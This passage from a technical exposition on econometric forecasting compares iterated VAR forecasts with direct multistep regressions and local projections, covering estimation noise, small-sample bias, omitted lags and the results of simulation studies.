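This sum is double, unlike the sum for shocks, because the same coefficient errors recur in every round and make the mistakes from different rounds correlated. One period ahead, only the i = j = 0 term remains. Its trace is Kp + 1, the number of coefficients in an equation, which gives the earlier result.

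Applied to y in the running example, with 100 observations and estimated constants, the formula gives:

| Horizon | Error variance from shocks | Added by estimation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.06 | 4% |
| 4 | 2.09 | 0.11 | 5% |
| 10 | 3.17 | 0.31 | 10% |
| 20 | 3.55 | 0.47 | 13% |
| Limit | 3.60 | 0.56 | 15% |

Estimation error accumulates here, but it always stays far smaller than the error from shocks. The estimated means account for about 70 per cent of the estimation error at ten periods and about 90 per cent at twenty.

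In less persistent data, the error added by estimating the coefficients can fall as the horizon lengthens. Lütkepohl fits a VAR(2) to 73 quarters of growth in West German investment, income and consumption. Estimation raises the forecast error variance of investment growth by about 10 per cent one quarter ahead, but by only 6 per cent two quarters ahead.

### Why direct regressions are noisier

A direct regression avoids raising an estimate to a power, which might seem to make it safer. If the model is right, it is usually noisier. Ing (2004), in *Selecting Optimal Multistep Predictors for Autoregressive Processes of Unknown Order*, gives general formulas for both methods. With one lag and a known mean, the direct regression adds:

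(1 + 3a² + 5a⁴ + … + (2h − 1)·a²ʰ⁻²)·σ²/T

Every term is positive, so the total can only rise with the horizon. The direct coefficient is almost the same as the sample autocorrelation at lag h, and Bartlett's classic formula for the variance of that autocorrelation gives the same result. For a = 0.9, in units of σ²/T:

| Horizon | Coefficient error, iterated | Coefficient error, direct | Error in the mean, both methods |
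|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 31.2 | 42.4 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 46.3 | 77.2 |
| Limit | 0 | 50.1 | 100 |

The h-step coefficient is the h-th power of the one-step coefficient. The iterated forecast does better because it uses this relationship and the direct regression does not. At twenty periods the true coefficient is 0.12. With 100 observations, the standard error is about 0.12 for the iterated estimate and 0.30 for the direct one. The direct estimate would be negative about one time in three, although any power of a number near 0.9 is positive.

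Overlap between the observations adds to the problem. In a twenty-period direct regression, the errors for two neighboring dates share 19 of their 20 shocks, so 100 observations contain far less information than 100 independent ones would. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, point out that trying to fix this by imposing the links between horizons on the direct regressions just recovers the coefficients of the one-step model, which are much easier to estimate on their own. Their argument holds for VARs as well as for single series.

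With only one lag, the two forecasts differ little in total accuracy because shocks cause most of the error in both. With 100 observations and an estimated mean, the relative MSFE is 1.01 at five periods, 1.03 at ten and 1.06 at twenty.

Bhansali's *Direct Autoregressive Predictors for Multistep Prediction* (1997) derived the large-sample loss from using the direct method on a finite autoregression. According to Ing, these results mean that the direct forecast has more estimation error than the iterated forecast at every horizon beyond the first, if both methods use the same lags, including all those in the true model.

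The second half of that condition matters because a direct regression sometimes needs fewer lags than the one-step model. In Ing's example, a series depends on its last value with weight 0.9 and on the one before with weight −0.81. Three periods ahead, the weight on the older value is exactly zero, and a direct regression that leaves it out has about two thirds of the estimation error of the iterated two-lag forecast. With weights of 0.6 and −0.36, the older value also drops out, but the direct regression has 38 per cent more estimation error than the iterated forecast. Both cases require an exact coincidence between the coefficients, which the forecaster would have to know about or detect in the data.

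Chevillon and Hendry find, more surprisingly, that for a correct one-lag model with positive a, the direct forecast is more accurate even in large samples. This appears to result from a mistake in their variance for the direct estimates. Their formula gives reduced weight to the covariances between overlapping errors, such as half weight at two periods. These weights keep an estimated variance from turning negative, but the true variance includes each covariance in full.

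The difference is enough to reverse the ranking of the direct and iterated forecasts. For a = 0.9 and two periods, the direct forecast's coefficient error is 2.62 times σ²/T with the reduced weights, below the iterated forecast's 3.24. With the full weights it is 3.43, above the iterated figure. Chevillon and Hendry themselves mention that the direct method had done worse in earlier simulations with stationary data and a correct model.

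### Estimates that are too low on average

So far we have assumed that the estimates are noisy but right on average. In small samples, least squares also tends to underestimate persistence. A persistent series can spend a long time on one side of its true mean, which pulls the sample mean toward that side. The series then seems to return to its mean faster than it really does.

Under a standard approximation for a model with one lag and an estimated constant, the estimate of a is too low by (1 + 3a)/T on average. With a = 0.9 and 100 observations, this shortfall is 0.037, so the typical estimate is about 0.863. That is only 4 per cent too low, but its tenth power is 34 per cent too low, at 0.23 instead of 0.35. Chevillon and Hendry warn that higher powers of a badly biased estimate move further from the truth. This is correct for the proportional error, but the absolute gap grows from 0.04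 at one period to 0.12 at ten and then shrinks to 0.07 at twenty.

The forecasts therefore return to the mean too quickly. They are too low when the series starts above its mean and too high when it starts below, so under fairly general conditions the forecast errors still average zero. If the shocks have variance 1 and the series starts two standard deviations above its mean, the ten-period forecast is about 0.55 too low. The error from shocks at that horizon has a standard deviation of 2.15, so the bias would be hard to notice in any single forecast. Direct regressions have a similar bias because they use the same sample.

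### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster who calculates a range from V(h) alone assumes the coefficients are exact. In the seven-series VAR with 120 quarters, a one-step range meant to contain 95 per cent of outcomes would contain about 92 per cent, even if the forecaster knew the shock variance.

The shock variance must also be estimated from the data, and least squares makes the residuals smaller than the true shocks. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by T makes the estimated variance about 24 per cent too low in this example, and the range would then contain only 87 per cent of outcomes. Dividing by T − Kp − 1 corrects the estimated variance, but the range still leaves out the error in the coefficients.

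Lütkepohl tested the correction for coefficient error on 1,000 simulated samples from a two-series VAR(2). With 30 observations, the uncorrected 95 per cent ranges contained between 90 and 91 per cent of the next period's outcomes. Adding Ω(1)/T to the variance raised this to about 93 per cent. With 100 observations, the uncorrected ranges already contained about 94 or 95 per cent.

At long horizons, the downward bias in estimated persistence makes the ranges even narrower, because a series that seems to return quickly to its mean also seems to vary less. An estimate of 0.863 instead of 0.9 lowers the calculated long-run variance by 26 per cent. If the forecaster also ignores the error in the estimated mean, a 95 per cent range for a distant period, based on 100 observations, contains about 88 per cent of outcomes.

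## Algebra: single-target equations and wrong models

A forecaster who cares only about y can drop the equation for x, which leaves far fewer coefficients to estimate. But x will keep changing until the date being forecast, and y will keep responding to it, so the forecaster still has to account for future values of x.

### Where the forecast of x goes

A direct regression does not need to forecast x, because its weight on today's x includes every way that today's x affects the future y. In the running example, that weight is 0.52 at two periods. Of this, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 comes through next period's y, and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 comes through next period's x. The regression estimates only the total, which is enough to forecast y.

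Another option is to keep the one-step equation for y and get future values of x from a survey or a separate model, for example, but someone still has to forecast x. If the forecaster uses a one-lag autoregression for x, its coefficient with unlimited data would be about 0.865 instead of 0.8, because lagged x partly stands in for the missing y. Starting from y = 1 and x = 2, the forecast of next period's x is then 1.73 instead of 1.70, and the two-period forecast of y is 1.342 instead of 1.33.

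The loss of accuracy is tiny. The error variance of y rises from 1.410 to 1.413 at two periods ahead and from 3.17 to 3.20 at ten. The separate model for x ignores the effect of y on x, which is weak in this example. The shortcut would lose more accuracy where each variable strongly affects the other, as with Australian spending and incomes.

The forecaster can also put an assumed path for x into the one-step equation. If the assumed value of x next period is 2.2, the two-period forecast of y is 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 1.53. *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts* (McCracken and McGillicuddy, 2017) reports that Guerrieri and Welch used this method in 2012 to forecast banks' loan losses, using the economic scenarios that the Federal Reserve publishes for its stress tests.

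Forecasting y from an assumed path for x leaves out the uncertainty about x. If the path turns out to be right, the error variance of y is 1.25 instead of 1.41 at two periods ahead, and 1.33 instead of 3.17 at ten. Testing the equation with the actual values of x therefore makes it look far more accurate than it would be for someone who had to guess them.

A VAR can also forecast y from an assumed path for x. It starts from its ordinary forecast of y and adds a correction for each gap between the assumed x and its forecast of x. These corrections use information that iterating the single equation does not use. Since y affects later values of x, an unexpectedly high x suggests that y was high the period before.

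### When one equation and the whole VAR agree

A single-target equation and the VAR's equation for y give identical one-period-ahead forecasts if both are fitted by least squares with the same lags and the same sample. Both regress the same outcome on the same predictors, so least squares finds the same coefficients.

Estimating all the equations jointly also gives these coefficients, as noted earlier, even though it weights the residuals with the inverse of Σ. Write X for the table of predictors, Y for the outcomes of all K series and B for the coefficients. The condition for the minimum is:

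X′(Y − XB)Σ⁻¹ = 0

Multiplying by Σ removes the weights and leaves X′(Y − XB) = 0, which is the least-squares condition for each equation separately. So any difference in one-period-ahead accuracy between a VAR and a single-target equation must come from the lags, indicators, samples or estimation method (such as shrinkage), not from the VAR's extra equations.

At longer horizons the two approaches agree if the model is correct and the forecaster knows the coefficients. Applying the running example twice gives:

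y(t+2) = 0.29·y(t) + 0.52·x(t) + [0.5·(first shock to y) + 0.4·(first shock to x) + (second shock to y)]

The terms in brackets are future shocks, so they are uncorrelated with today's y and x. With unlimited data, a regression of y(t+2) on y(t) and x(t) therefore gives the coefficients 0.29 and 0.52, and its error is the sum in brackets. The iterated forecast has the same error, so both methods have the error variance of 1.41 calculated earlier.

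### One lag too few

Now suppose the true process is y(t) = 0.8·y(t−2) + shock, where the shock has variance 1, and the forecaster fits a model with one lag. Values one period apart are uncorrelated in this process, so the estimated coefficient is zero with unlimited data. The iterated forecast is therefore zero at every horizon, and its MSFE is the variance of the series, 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78. A direct regression of y(t+2) on y(t) has a coefficient of 0.8 and an MSFE of 1, so the relative MSFE, direct to iterated, is 0.36.

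This example favors the direct method because the horizon equals the missing lag. At one and three periods ahead, a one-lag direct regression is as useless as the iterated forecast. Iterating a two-lag model would give an MSFE of 1 at two periods, and anyone who plotted the data against their own past values would see that the second lag was missing.

A milder case is y(t) = 0.5·y(t−1) + 0.3·y(t−2) + shock. If the forecaster again fits only one lag, the MSFEs with unlimited data are:

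| Horizon | Correct two-lag model | One lag, direct | One lag, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.22 |

The iterated forecast is worse than the direct one at every horizon after the first, but never by more than about 6 per cent. The gap is widest around the fifth period, at 0.10, and then closes as both forecasts approach the mean. So in a stable model, the error from a missing lag grows at first and then fades, much like the error from a wrong coefficient.

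With unlimited data, the direct forecast's MSFE can't be higher than the iterated forecast's in this comparison. When the model is linear, both forecasts are weighted sums of the same latest observations, and the direct regression's weights minimize the squared error at the chosen horizon. If d is the column of differences between the two sets of weights and Γ is the matrix of average products of the predictors, the iterated forecast's MSFE is higher by d′Γd. McCracken and McGillicuddy cite Findley (1983), Bhansali (1997) and Schorfheide (2005) for the general argument that, under certain assumptions, direct forecasts are more robust to misspecification.

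With limited data, the forecaster has to weigh this bias against the direct regression's extra estimation noise. For 100 observations, the noise formulas for a correct one-lag model with the same persistence give extra noise of roughly 0.03 at four periods and 0.07 at ten. The direct regression removes a bias of 0.10 at four periods but only 0.05 at ten. The direct forecast would therefore be better at four periods and slightly worse at ten, the opposite of what one would expect if errors from a wrong model simply accumulated with the horizon.

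More data favor the direct method because they reduce noise but not bias. But they also reduce the noise that comes from adding lags to the iterated model. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* calculates expected losses six periods ahead when a one-lag VAR is correct and when it omits some later lags. One lag gives the lowest loss if the model is correct, but if later lags are missing, adding lags reduces the bias enough to outweigh the extra noise.

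### Can an iterated model match any direct one?

Green and colleagues question the usual view that iterated forecasts are more biased. They report that for linear models the two methods have the same bias, so the "structural gap" between them is zero. This seems to contradict the omitted-lag examples because of how they define bias and how little of the linear case their proof covers.

They take a one-step model with two lags and weights b₁ and b₂. Iterating it twice gives:

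forecast of y(t+2) = (b₁² + b₂)·y(t) + b₁b₂·y(t−1)

Suppose the best direct regression has weights α₁ and α₂. A one-step model with weights b₁ and b₂ matches them if b₂ = α₁ − b₁² and b₁b₂ = α₂. Substituting the first equation into the second gives b₁³ − α₁b₁ + α₂ = 0. A cubic equation with real coefficients always has at least one real solution, so some one-step model reproduces the direct forecast. This proof covers only two lags and two steps.

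The result fails with one lag because the iterated two-step weight is b², which can't be negative. If y(t) = −0.8·y(t−2) + shock, the direct regression has a weight of −0.8 and an MSFE of 1, while the best iterated one-lag model forecasts zero and has an MSFE of 2.78. The result also fails with three lags. If y(t) = −0.8·y(t−4) + shock, the direct two-step weights on the last three values are 0, 0 and −0.8. Matching the two zeros requires b₂ = −b₁² and b₃ = b₁³, which makes the last weight b₁⁴, and this can't be negative either.

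Even when a matching model exists, least squares may not produce it. In the first omitted-lag example, a one-step weight of 0.894 would have given the right two-step weight, because 0.894² = 0.8. But that weight gives a one-step MSFE of 5.0, compared with 2.78 for a weight of zero, so the one-step least-squares estimate is zero. The same happens in the case the proof does cover. If y(t) = 0.8·y(t−3) + shock and the model has two lags, the matching weights are −0.93 and −0.86, but least squares sets both to zero. The iterated two-step forecast again has an MSFE of 2.78, compared with 1 for the direct forecast.

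An iterated model could therefore achieve the zero gap if the forecaster chose its coefficients to minimize the two-step error, but hardly anyone estimates a VAR that way.

For nonlinear models, Green and colleagues argue that iterating can even reduce bias. They add a product term to the one-step model:

forecast of y(t+1) = b₁·y(t) + b₂·y(t−1) + b₃·y(t)·y(t−1)

Substituting this forecast into the next round and collecting terms gives the following two-step weights:

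| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| y(t) | b₁² + b₂ |
| y(t−1) | b₁b₂ |
| y(t)·y(t−1) | b₃(b₁ + b₂) |
| y(t)² | b₁b₃ |
| y(t)²·y(t−1) | b₃² |

The paper prints the first two weights as b₁ + b₂² and 2b₁b₂. This appears to be a misprint, since the paper's linear formula gives them correctly, but the error is repeated in the appendix, where the weights set the range of the test problems. If the authors' code contains the same error, the range for the second weight was twice as wide as it should have been.

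Their main point still holds after the correction. Iterating produces squared terms that a direct model of the same form lacks, which helps if the true process contains such terms. However, the iterated model has five terms but only three free coefficients, so it gains less flexibility than five independent terms would provide. For example, the product of the second and fifth weights must equal b₁b₃ times b₂b₃.

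Green and colleagues also tested small neural networks on ETTm1, a standard set of readings from an electricity transformer. The networks used the last 50 readings to forecast two steps ahead, and the iterated network had a lower error than the direct one. But they trained the iterated network on its two-step error, so the result is a fair test of what iterated models can represent, though not of the usual practice of fitting a model to one step and applying it repeatedly.

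Their treatment of measurement error is more relevant to ordinary forecasting. In their simulations, noisy measurements favored the direct method, and a simple case shows why. Suppose 90 per cent of a series' value carries over to the next period, but a fifth of the variance in the published figures is measurement noise. A one-lag regression on these figures has a coefficient of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, because the noise in today's figure does not help predict tomorrow's. The correct weight on today's figure for a forecast four periods ahead is 0.8 × 0.9⁴ = 0.52, because the discount for noise should apply only once. Iterating the one-lag regression applies the discount four times, which reduces the weight to 0.72⁴ = 0.27.

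This is the popular picture of compounding, in which a flaw in the one-step model does more harm each time the forecaster reapplies the model. But the flaw makes the iterated forecast's MSFE only 9 per cent higher than the direct forecast's at four periods and 6 per cent higher at ten. Adding lags would help here too, because averaging several past figures cancels some of the noise.

### Evidence from research on the effects of shocks

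Economists have studied the choice between iterated and direct methods most closely outside forecasting, when estimating how a shock, such as a surprise rise in interest rates, changes the economy over the following years. A VAR estimates this effect by iteration. The direct alternative, a local projection, regresses the outcome h periods after the shock on the shock itself, with lagged values of the series as controls. The coefficient on the shock is the estimated effect.

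Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2021), in *Local Projections and VARs Estimate the Same Impulse Responses*, proved that local projections and VARs give the same effects in unlimited data if the number of lags is unrestricted. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Local Projections or VARs?*, add that with p lags the estimates are usually very close up to horizon p and may differ after that. A VAR with p lags captures well how observations up to p periods apart are related, but it extrapolates beyond that distance.

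This does not always hold for forecasts. With y(t) = 0.8·y(t−3) + shock and two fitted lags again, both methods correctly give a shock no effect on y two periods later, but the direct forecast at that horizon has an MSFE of 1 and the iterated one 2.78. The forecasts differ because they also need the right weights on older data, while the effect of a new shock depends on a single coefficient.

Ludwig (2026) found a more exact link. As Nemtyrev and Boldea (2026) summarize it in *Targeted Local Projections*, a local projection with p lags is a combination of VARs with between p and p + h − 1 lags. The simplest case takes one line to derive. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the coefficients of a two-lag model for a single series, and r the coefficient of a one-lag model. Predicting y(t+2) from y(t+1) and y(t), and then replacing y(t+1) by its prediction from y(t), gives:

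direct two-step weight = φ₁·r + φ₂

In the first omitted-lag example, φ₁ and r are zero and φ₂ is 0.8, so the direct weight is 0.8. The iterated one-lag forecast applies r twice, so its weight is r² = 0. Comparing direct and iterated forecasts "with the same number of lags" is therefore less equal than it sounds, because the direct regression implicitly draws on longer models, which also makes it noisier.

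*Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic* (2024) works out what happens when a VAR is only slightly wrong. For a single series, the setup is:

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + u(t) + [α₁·u(t−1) + α₂·u(t−2) + …]/√T

The terms in brackets are dynamics that the fitted one-lag model leaves out. Dividing them by √T keeps them about as large as the sampling noise, so that neither dominates. The bias in the VAR's estimate of a shock's effect after h periods is approximately 1/√T times:

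h·aʰ⁻¹·(1 − a²)·(α₁ + α₂·a + α₃·a² + …) − (α₁·aʰ⁻¹ + α₂·aʰ⁻² + … + αₕ)

The first part arises because the omitted dynamics distort the estimate of a. Iterating multiplies this distortion by h·aʰ⁻¹, the same factor that applied to random errors in the coefficient. The second part is the effect of those dynamics themselves, which the fitted model leaves out.

The two parts can offset each other. Suppose a = 0.9, T = 100, and α₁ = 1, with the other terms zero, so last period's shock has a leftover weight of 0.1. By exact calculation, the VAR underestimates the effect of a one-unit shock by 0.08 after one period and 0.01 after five, then overestimates it by 0.03 after ten and 0.04 after twenty. The error then returns to zero. Under Nemtyrev and Boldea's formula, only the rate at which the VAR's bias shrinks with the sample size can be the same across horizons, though they describe the bias itself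 as the same.

A local projection largely avoids this bias. Its error from omitted dynamics is the product of how strongly those dynamics affect the outcome and how strongly they correlate with the shock after accounting for the controls. If the model is nearly right, both are small and their product is much smaller. This keeps the bias in the shock's coefficient small, but a direct forecast that omits useful lags still lacks their information and is less accurate than it could be.

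The same paper derives a "no free lunch" result about confidence intervals. M measures the size of the omitted dynamics. In the example M = 1, so they account for only about 1 per cent of the variance of the one-step errors. Over all omitted dynamics of that size, the largest possible squared bias of the VAR is M² times the difference between the local projection's sampling variance and the VAR's. The more precise the VAR appears relative to the local projection, the more biased it could be. With M = 1 and a VAR standard error half as large as the local projection's, the VAR's 95 per cent interval may contain the true effect as little as 59 per cent of the time. To guard against this bias, the VAR needs so many lags that it is no more precise than the local projection.

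This worst-case result concerns whether the intervals achieve their stated coverage. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend local projections or long VARs for that reason, but they acknowledge that short VARs usually have lower mean squared error. A forecaster judged by MSFE has no general reason to follow the recommendation.

Nemtyrev and Boldea try to get some of both advantages by averaging the two estimates, with a separate weight for each horizon. If both methods use the same lags and the shocks are independent with an unchanging distribution, the weight on the local projection is:

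1 − (variance of local projection − variance of VAR)/(difference between the two estimates)²

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the standard errors are 0.30 and 0.12, like those of the direct and iterated coefficients in the earlier twenty-period example. If the two estimates differ by 0.2, sampling noise could easily explain the difference, and the formula puts all the weight on the VAR. If they differ by 0.5, the VAR is probably biased, and the local projection gets a weight of 0.70. In their simulations the average was much less noisy than the local projection at long horizons, and its intervals were more reliable than the VAR's, but they still fell short when the VAR had only one lag.

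Adding lags does not fix every wrong model. In *State-Dependent Local Projections and Vector Autoregressions*, Winkler (2026) considers an economy that switches between two states. In one, a unit shock raises the outcome by 0.5, and 85 per cent of the effect carries over to the next period. In the other, it raises the outcome by 1.5, but only 20 per cent carries over. The economy has an 80 per cent chance of staying in its current state each period.

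If the economy starts in the first state, the effect one period after the shock is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 if it stays there and 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.30 if it switches. The probability-weighted average is 0.40, which a direct regression that conditions on the starting state recovers. The usual VAR calculation multiplies the average initial effect, 0.7, by the first state's persistence, 0.85, and gets 0.595, which is larger than either possible effect. Using average persistence instead still gives 0.504. Both results are too high because multiplying averages ignores that larger effects fade faster in this economy.

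Direct and iterated predictions, which usually agree, differ here because the VAR conditions on a new state at each step. Winkler instead estimates a separate VAR for each step, all conditioned on the state before the shock. These estimates match the local projection's at horizons up to the number of lags, and in his simulations they were less noisy than the local projection's at long horizons.

### When the forecaster is given the future of x

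McCracken and McGillicuddy show that a wrong model can also spoil conditional forecasts, even one period ahead. In their example, inflation y and the interest rate x follow:

y(t+1) = b·x(t) + shock to y

x(t+1) = c·x(t) + shock to x

Both shocks have variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The forecaster knows next period's interest rate and wants to forecast next period's inflation. A correct VAR forecasts inflation as b·x(t) + ρ·(x(t+1) − c·x(t)). The term in brackets is the surprise in the interest rate, which is informative because the shocks are correlated. The MSFE of this forecast is 1 − ρ².

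The alternative model regresses inflation on only the interest rate of the same period. It ignores x(t), and its MSFE is 1 − ρ² + (b − cρ)², which is never lower than that of the correct VAR. The two MSFEs are equal if b = cρ, because last period's interest rate then adds no information once this period's is known.

Suppose the VAR's interest-rate equation uses the value from two periods ago instead of the latest one. Its inflation equation is still correct, but the VAR mismeasures the surprise in the new interest rate. The variance of the measured surprise rises from 1 to 1 + c², while its covariance with the inflation shock stays at ρ. The best weight on the surprise is the covariance divided by the variance, ρ/(1 + c²), which gives an MSFE of 1 − ρ²/(1 + c²). McCracken and McGillicuddy use ρ/√(1 + c²) as the weight instead, which slightly overstates the VAR's MSFE.

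With ρ = c = 0.6 and b = 0.36, the MSFE is 0.64 for the bare regression and 0.735 for the misspecified VAR, or 0.743 with their weight. So their conclusion that the bare regression can be more accurate holds. These values satisfy b = cρ, which is ideal for the bare regression, but it would still be more accurate for any b between about 0.05 and 0.67.

A slightly larger single-target equation would be safer than either. Regressing inflation on both the current and the previous interest rate gives an MSFE of 1 − ρ² for any value of b, and it needs no equation for the interest rate. The direct conditional forecasts that McCracken and McGillicuddy test on past data use this larger type of equation, and they did clearly better than VARs mainly for nominal series such as prices and wages.

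In their last example, both of the VAR's equations are right, but the correlation between the shocks changes from −0.5 to 0.5 just before the forecast. With b = 0 and c = 0.6, a high interest rate still lowers the VAR's inflation forecast even though it has become a sign of high inflation, and the VAR's MSFE is 1.75. The bare regression makes the same mistake but puts less weight on the interest rate, and its MSFE is 1.48. Ignoring the interest rate would have given an MSFE of 1.

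## Simulations in which the true process is known

The formulas so far hold for large samples or for models that are nearly right. Forecasters often have neither, and must also choose lags and indicators from the same short history. A simulation can include all these difficulties. The researcher invents a process, generates many artificial histories from it, applies each forecasting method to every history and averages the squared errors.

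Researchers who know the true process can separate the causes of error, for example by leaving out a series to make the model wrong by a known amount. But they cannot learn from a simulation which invented process resembles a real economy, and an invented process may happen to suit one of the methods being tested.

### An indicator that takes three periods to matter

Pesaran and colleagues simulated a target series that depends on its past and on a few factors, which are movements common to many series. The forecaster cannot observe the factors and must estimate each from 30 noisy series. A factor-augmented VAR then forecasts the target from its past and the factors, and forecasts the factors from their own past.

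They generated 10,000 histories for each setting, with 60, 120 or 240 observations for estimation, and compared iterated and direct forecasts up to 24 periods ahead. In one process, two factors both helped to predict the target one period later. Iterated forecasts of this target had a lower MSFE than direct ones at every horizon from three periods on, for every sample size, whether they used AIC or BIC to choose the model. The gap narrowed as the sample grew and widened as the horizon lengthened, as the formulas for estimation noise imply.

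The other process was designed to cause trouble for iteration. Its three factors form a chain: the third affects the second a period later, the second affects the first, and only the first affects the target. News in the third factor therefore takes three periods to reach the target. When the target was highly predictable (80 per cent of its variance one period ahead) and AIC chose the models, the factor-augmented forecasts had these relative MSFEs, direct to iterated:

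| Observations | 3 periods | 6 periods | 12 periods | 24 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| 120 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 240 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The direct forecasts were more accurate than the iterated ones only at three periods ahead, and this was because AIC selected the iterated model's factors by their fit one period ahead, where the second and third factors are useless. With unlimited data and observed factors, a one-lag model of the target and the first factor alone would have an MSFE of 5.37 at three periods, and including all three factors would lower it to 4.24. The simulated iterated forecast had an MSFE of 5.44 even with 240 observations, so AIC must usually have left out the other two factors.

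The harm therefore came from the choice of variables, not from applying the model repeatedly. A VAR that kept all three factors would have propagated their effects to the target.

Always predicting the mean would give an MSFE of about 5.61 in this process, so the iterated forecast barely improved on the mean at three periods. At 24 periods with 60 observations, the direct forecast's MSFE was 7.25, much worse than predicting the mean.

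When the target was only 20 per cent predictable, the iterated factor-augmented forecasts were more accurate than the direct ones at every horizon and sample size, though the margin was less than 1 per cent at three periods ahead with 240 observations. Pesaran and colleagues concluded that misspecification has to be quite large before direct forecasts do better.

### Correcting direct regressions for overlap

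Pesaran and colleagues tried two main remedies for the overlapping errors of direct regressions.

One is seemingly unrelated regression equations, or SURE, which divides the data into h sets of dates spaced h periods apart, so that errors within a set do not overlap. For two-period forecasts, the sets are the odd-numbered and even-numbered dates. SURE then fits all the sets together with the same coefficients, allowing for correlation between errors in different sets. For the figures they reported, though, they used SURE only to choose the model and then estimated its coefficients by ordinary least squares, so the figures test whether SURE leads to a better choice of model but not how well it estimates coefficients.

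The other remedy changes the penalty in AIC. Ordinary AIC counts coefficients, which is appropriate if the errors are independent. When errors overlap, a persistent indicator can fit them by chance more easily, so it should cost more. The modified criterion replaces the number of coefficients with:

tr[(Z′Z)⁻¹·Z′SZ]/h

Z is the table of predictors. S is a matrix with h on its diagonal and entries that fall by one with each step away from it, down to zero. If S had only its diagonal, the formula would give the ordinary count of coefficients. In a twelve-period regression, an indicator with no persistence counts as one coefficient, but the third factor in the chain, which carries over 75 per cent of its value each period, counts as about five.

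Both remedies worked best at long horizons. In the two-factor process at 24 periods, SURE improved the direct factor-augmented forecasts in all six cases and the modified AIC improved them in five. At six periods, SURE improved them in four cases and the modified AIC in three.

The modified AIC and SURE improved the direct forecast too little to change the ranking. In the highly predictable chain process, with 60 observations and a horizon of twelve periods, the direct forecast's MSFE was 6.59 with ordinary AIC, 6.47 with the modified version and 6.33 with SURE. Switching to BIC lowered it to 6.22, while the iterated forecast chosen by AIC had an MSFE of 5.72. The modified AIC could also make the direct forecast worse. For autoregressions on the target alone, with 60 observations and a horizon of 24 periods, it raised the MSFE from 7.66 to 9.23.

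### Three priors for the same VAR

Sugita (2022), in *Forecasting with Bayesian vector autoregressive models*, asked whether shrinkage changes the comparison. He simulated two processes, one with unit roots and one stationary, each with four series and four lags. He generated 100 histories of 150 observations from each and made forecasts 2, 4, 8 and 12 periods ahead, starting when about 80 observations were available.

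He estimated each VAR with three priors, or sets of prior beliefs:

- A loose prior has almost no influence, so the estimates are close to least squares.
- The Minnesota prior pulls every series towards a random walk. It sets the expected weight on a series' own last value to 1 and all other weights to 0, and it pulls harder on longer lags.
- Stochastic search variable selection, or SSVS, gives each coefficient an on-off switch. It pulls a coefficient almost to zero when the switch is off and leaves it nearly free when the switch is on.

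Two periods ahead, with four or eight lags, the average relative MSFE was always between 0.97 and 1.06. At twelve periods the differences were larger:

| Prior | Unit roots, 4 lags | Unit roots, 8 lags | Stationary, 4 lags | Stationary, 8 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1.34 | 1.45 | 1.27 | 1.47 |
| Minnesota | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| SSVS | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.21 |

The iterated forecasts did better with the loose prior and SSVS, and their advantage grew with the horizon. But the true process has four lags and the models used either four or eight, so these comparisons do not test what happens when the VAR omits part of that process.

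The Minnesota prior is the exception, probably because Sugita made it too strong for the process with unit roots. In that process, the fourth series has a true weight of 0 on its own last value. The prior for that weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the true value is 20 standard deviations from the mean. Sugita says the prior distorted the coefficients. This is misspecification, though the forecaster caused it by shrinking the coefficients towards the wrong values.

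SSVS with iteration had the lowest average MSFE at every horizon, but the processes suited it. Only 11 of the 64 lag coefficients are nonzero in the unit-root process, where no series depends on another's past, and only 19 are nonzero in the stationary one. A method that effectively removes some coefficients should do well on such processes, and might do less well if many small coefficients mattered.

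Still, the example shows that shrinkage can greatly reduce the harm unnecessary lags do to an iterated forecast. In the unit-root process, going from four lags to eight raised the twelve-period MSFE by 26 per cent with the loose prior but by only 4 per cent with SSVS.

The results also varied widely between histories. With the loose prior, four lags and unit roots, the relative MSFE at twelve periods averaged 1.34, but its 95 per cent range ran from 0.82 to 2.16. The direct forecast had the lower MSFE in 12 of the 100 histories, so an economist with only one real history could get the opposite of the average result.

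### Responses to shocks in 6,000 processes

Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2022), in *Local Projections vs. VARs*, used 6,000 processes, so their results depend much less on the choice of individual processes than those of a study with only two. They started from a factor model fitted to 207 American economic series, drew random sets of five series from it, and treated the model's implied behavior for each set as a separate process. No VAR with a finite number of lags describes these processes exactly, so every VAR in the study was at least slightly wrong.

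Li and colleagues compared VARs with local projections as ways to estimate how a shock changes a series over time, not as ways to forecast. The local projections had less bias but much more variance at intermediate and long horizons. On average, a researcher would have to weight squared bias about four times as heavily as variance to be indifferent between the two methods.

The trade-off also applies to forecasting, where MSFE weights squared bias and variance equally. On these processes, that weighting favors the VAR on average. The size of the advantage does not carry over to forecasting, because a forecast uses the coefficients on all the lags and its error includes future shocks, which affect both methods equally.

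Shrinkage greatly reduced the variance of both methods but usually increased their bias moderately. Unless bias was an overwhelming concern, local projections smoothed across horizons did best at short horizons, and VARs, with or without shrinkage, did best at longer ones. With very persistent data, the Bayesian VAR's long-horizon results depended on the choice of prior.

Li and colleagues also give a small example that shows how wrong a VAR must be before it loses:

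y(t) = a·y(t−1) + ε₁(t) + ε₂(t) + (α/√T)·ε₂(t−1)

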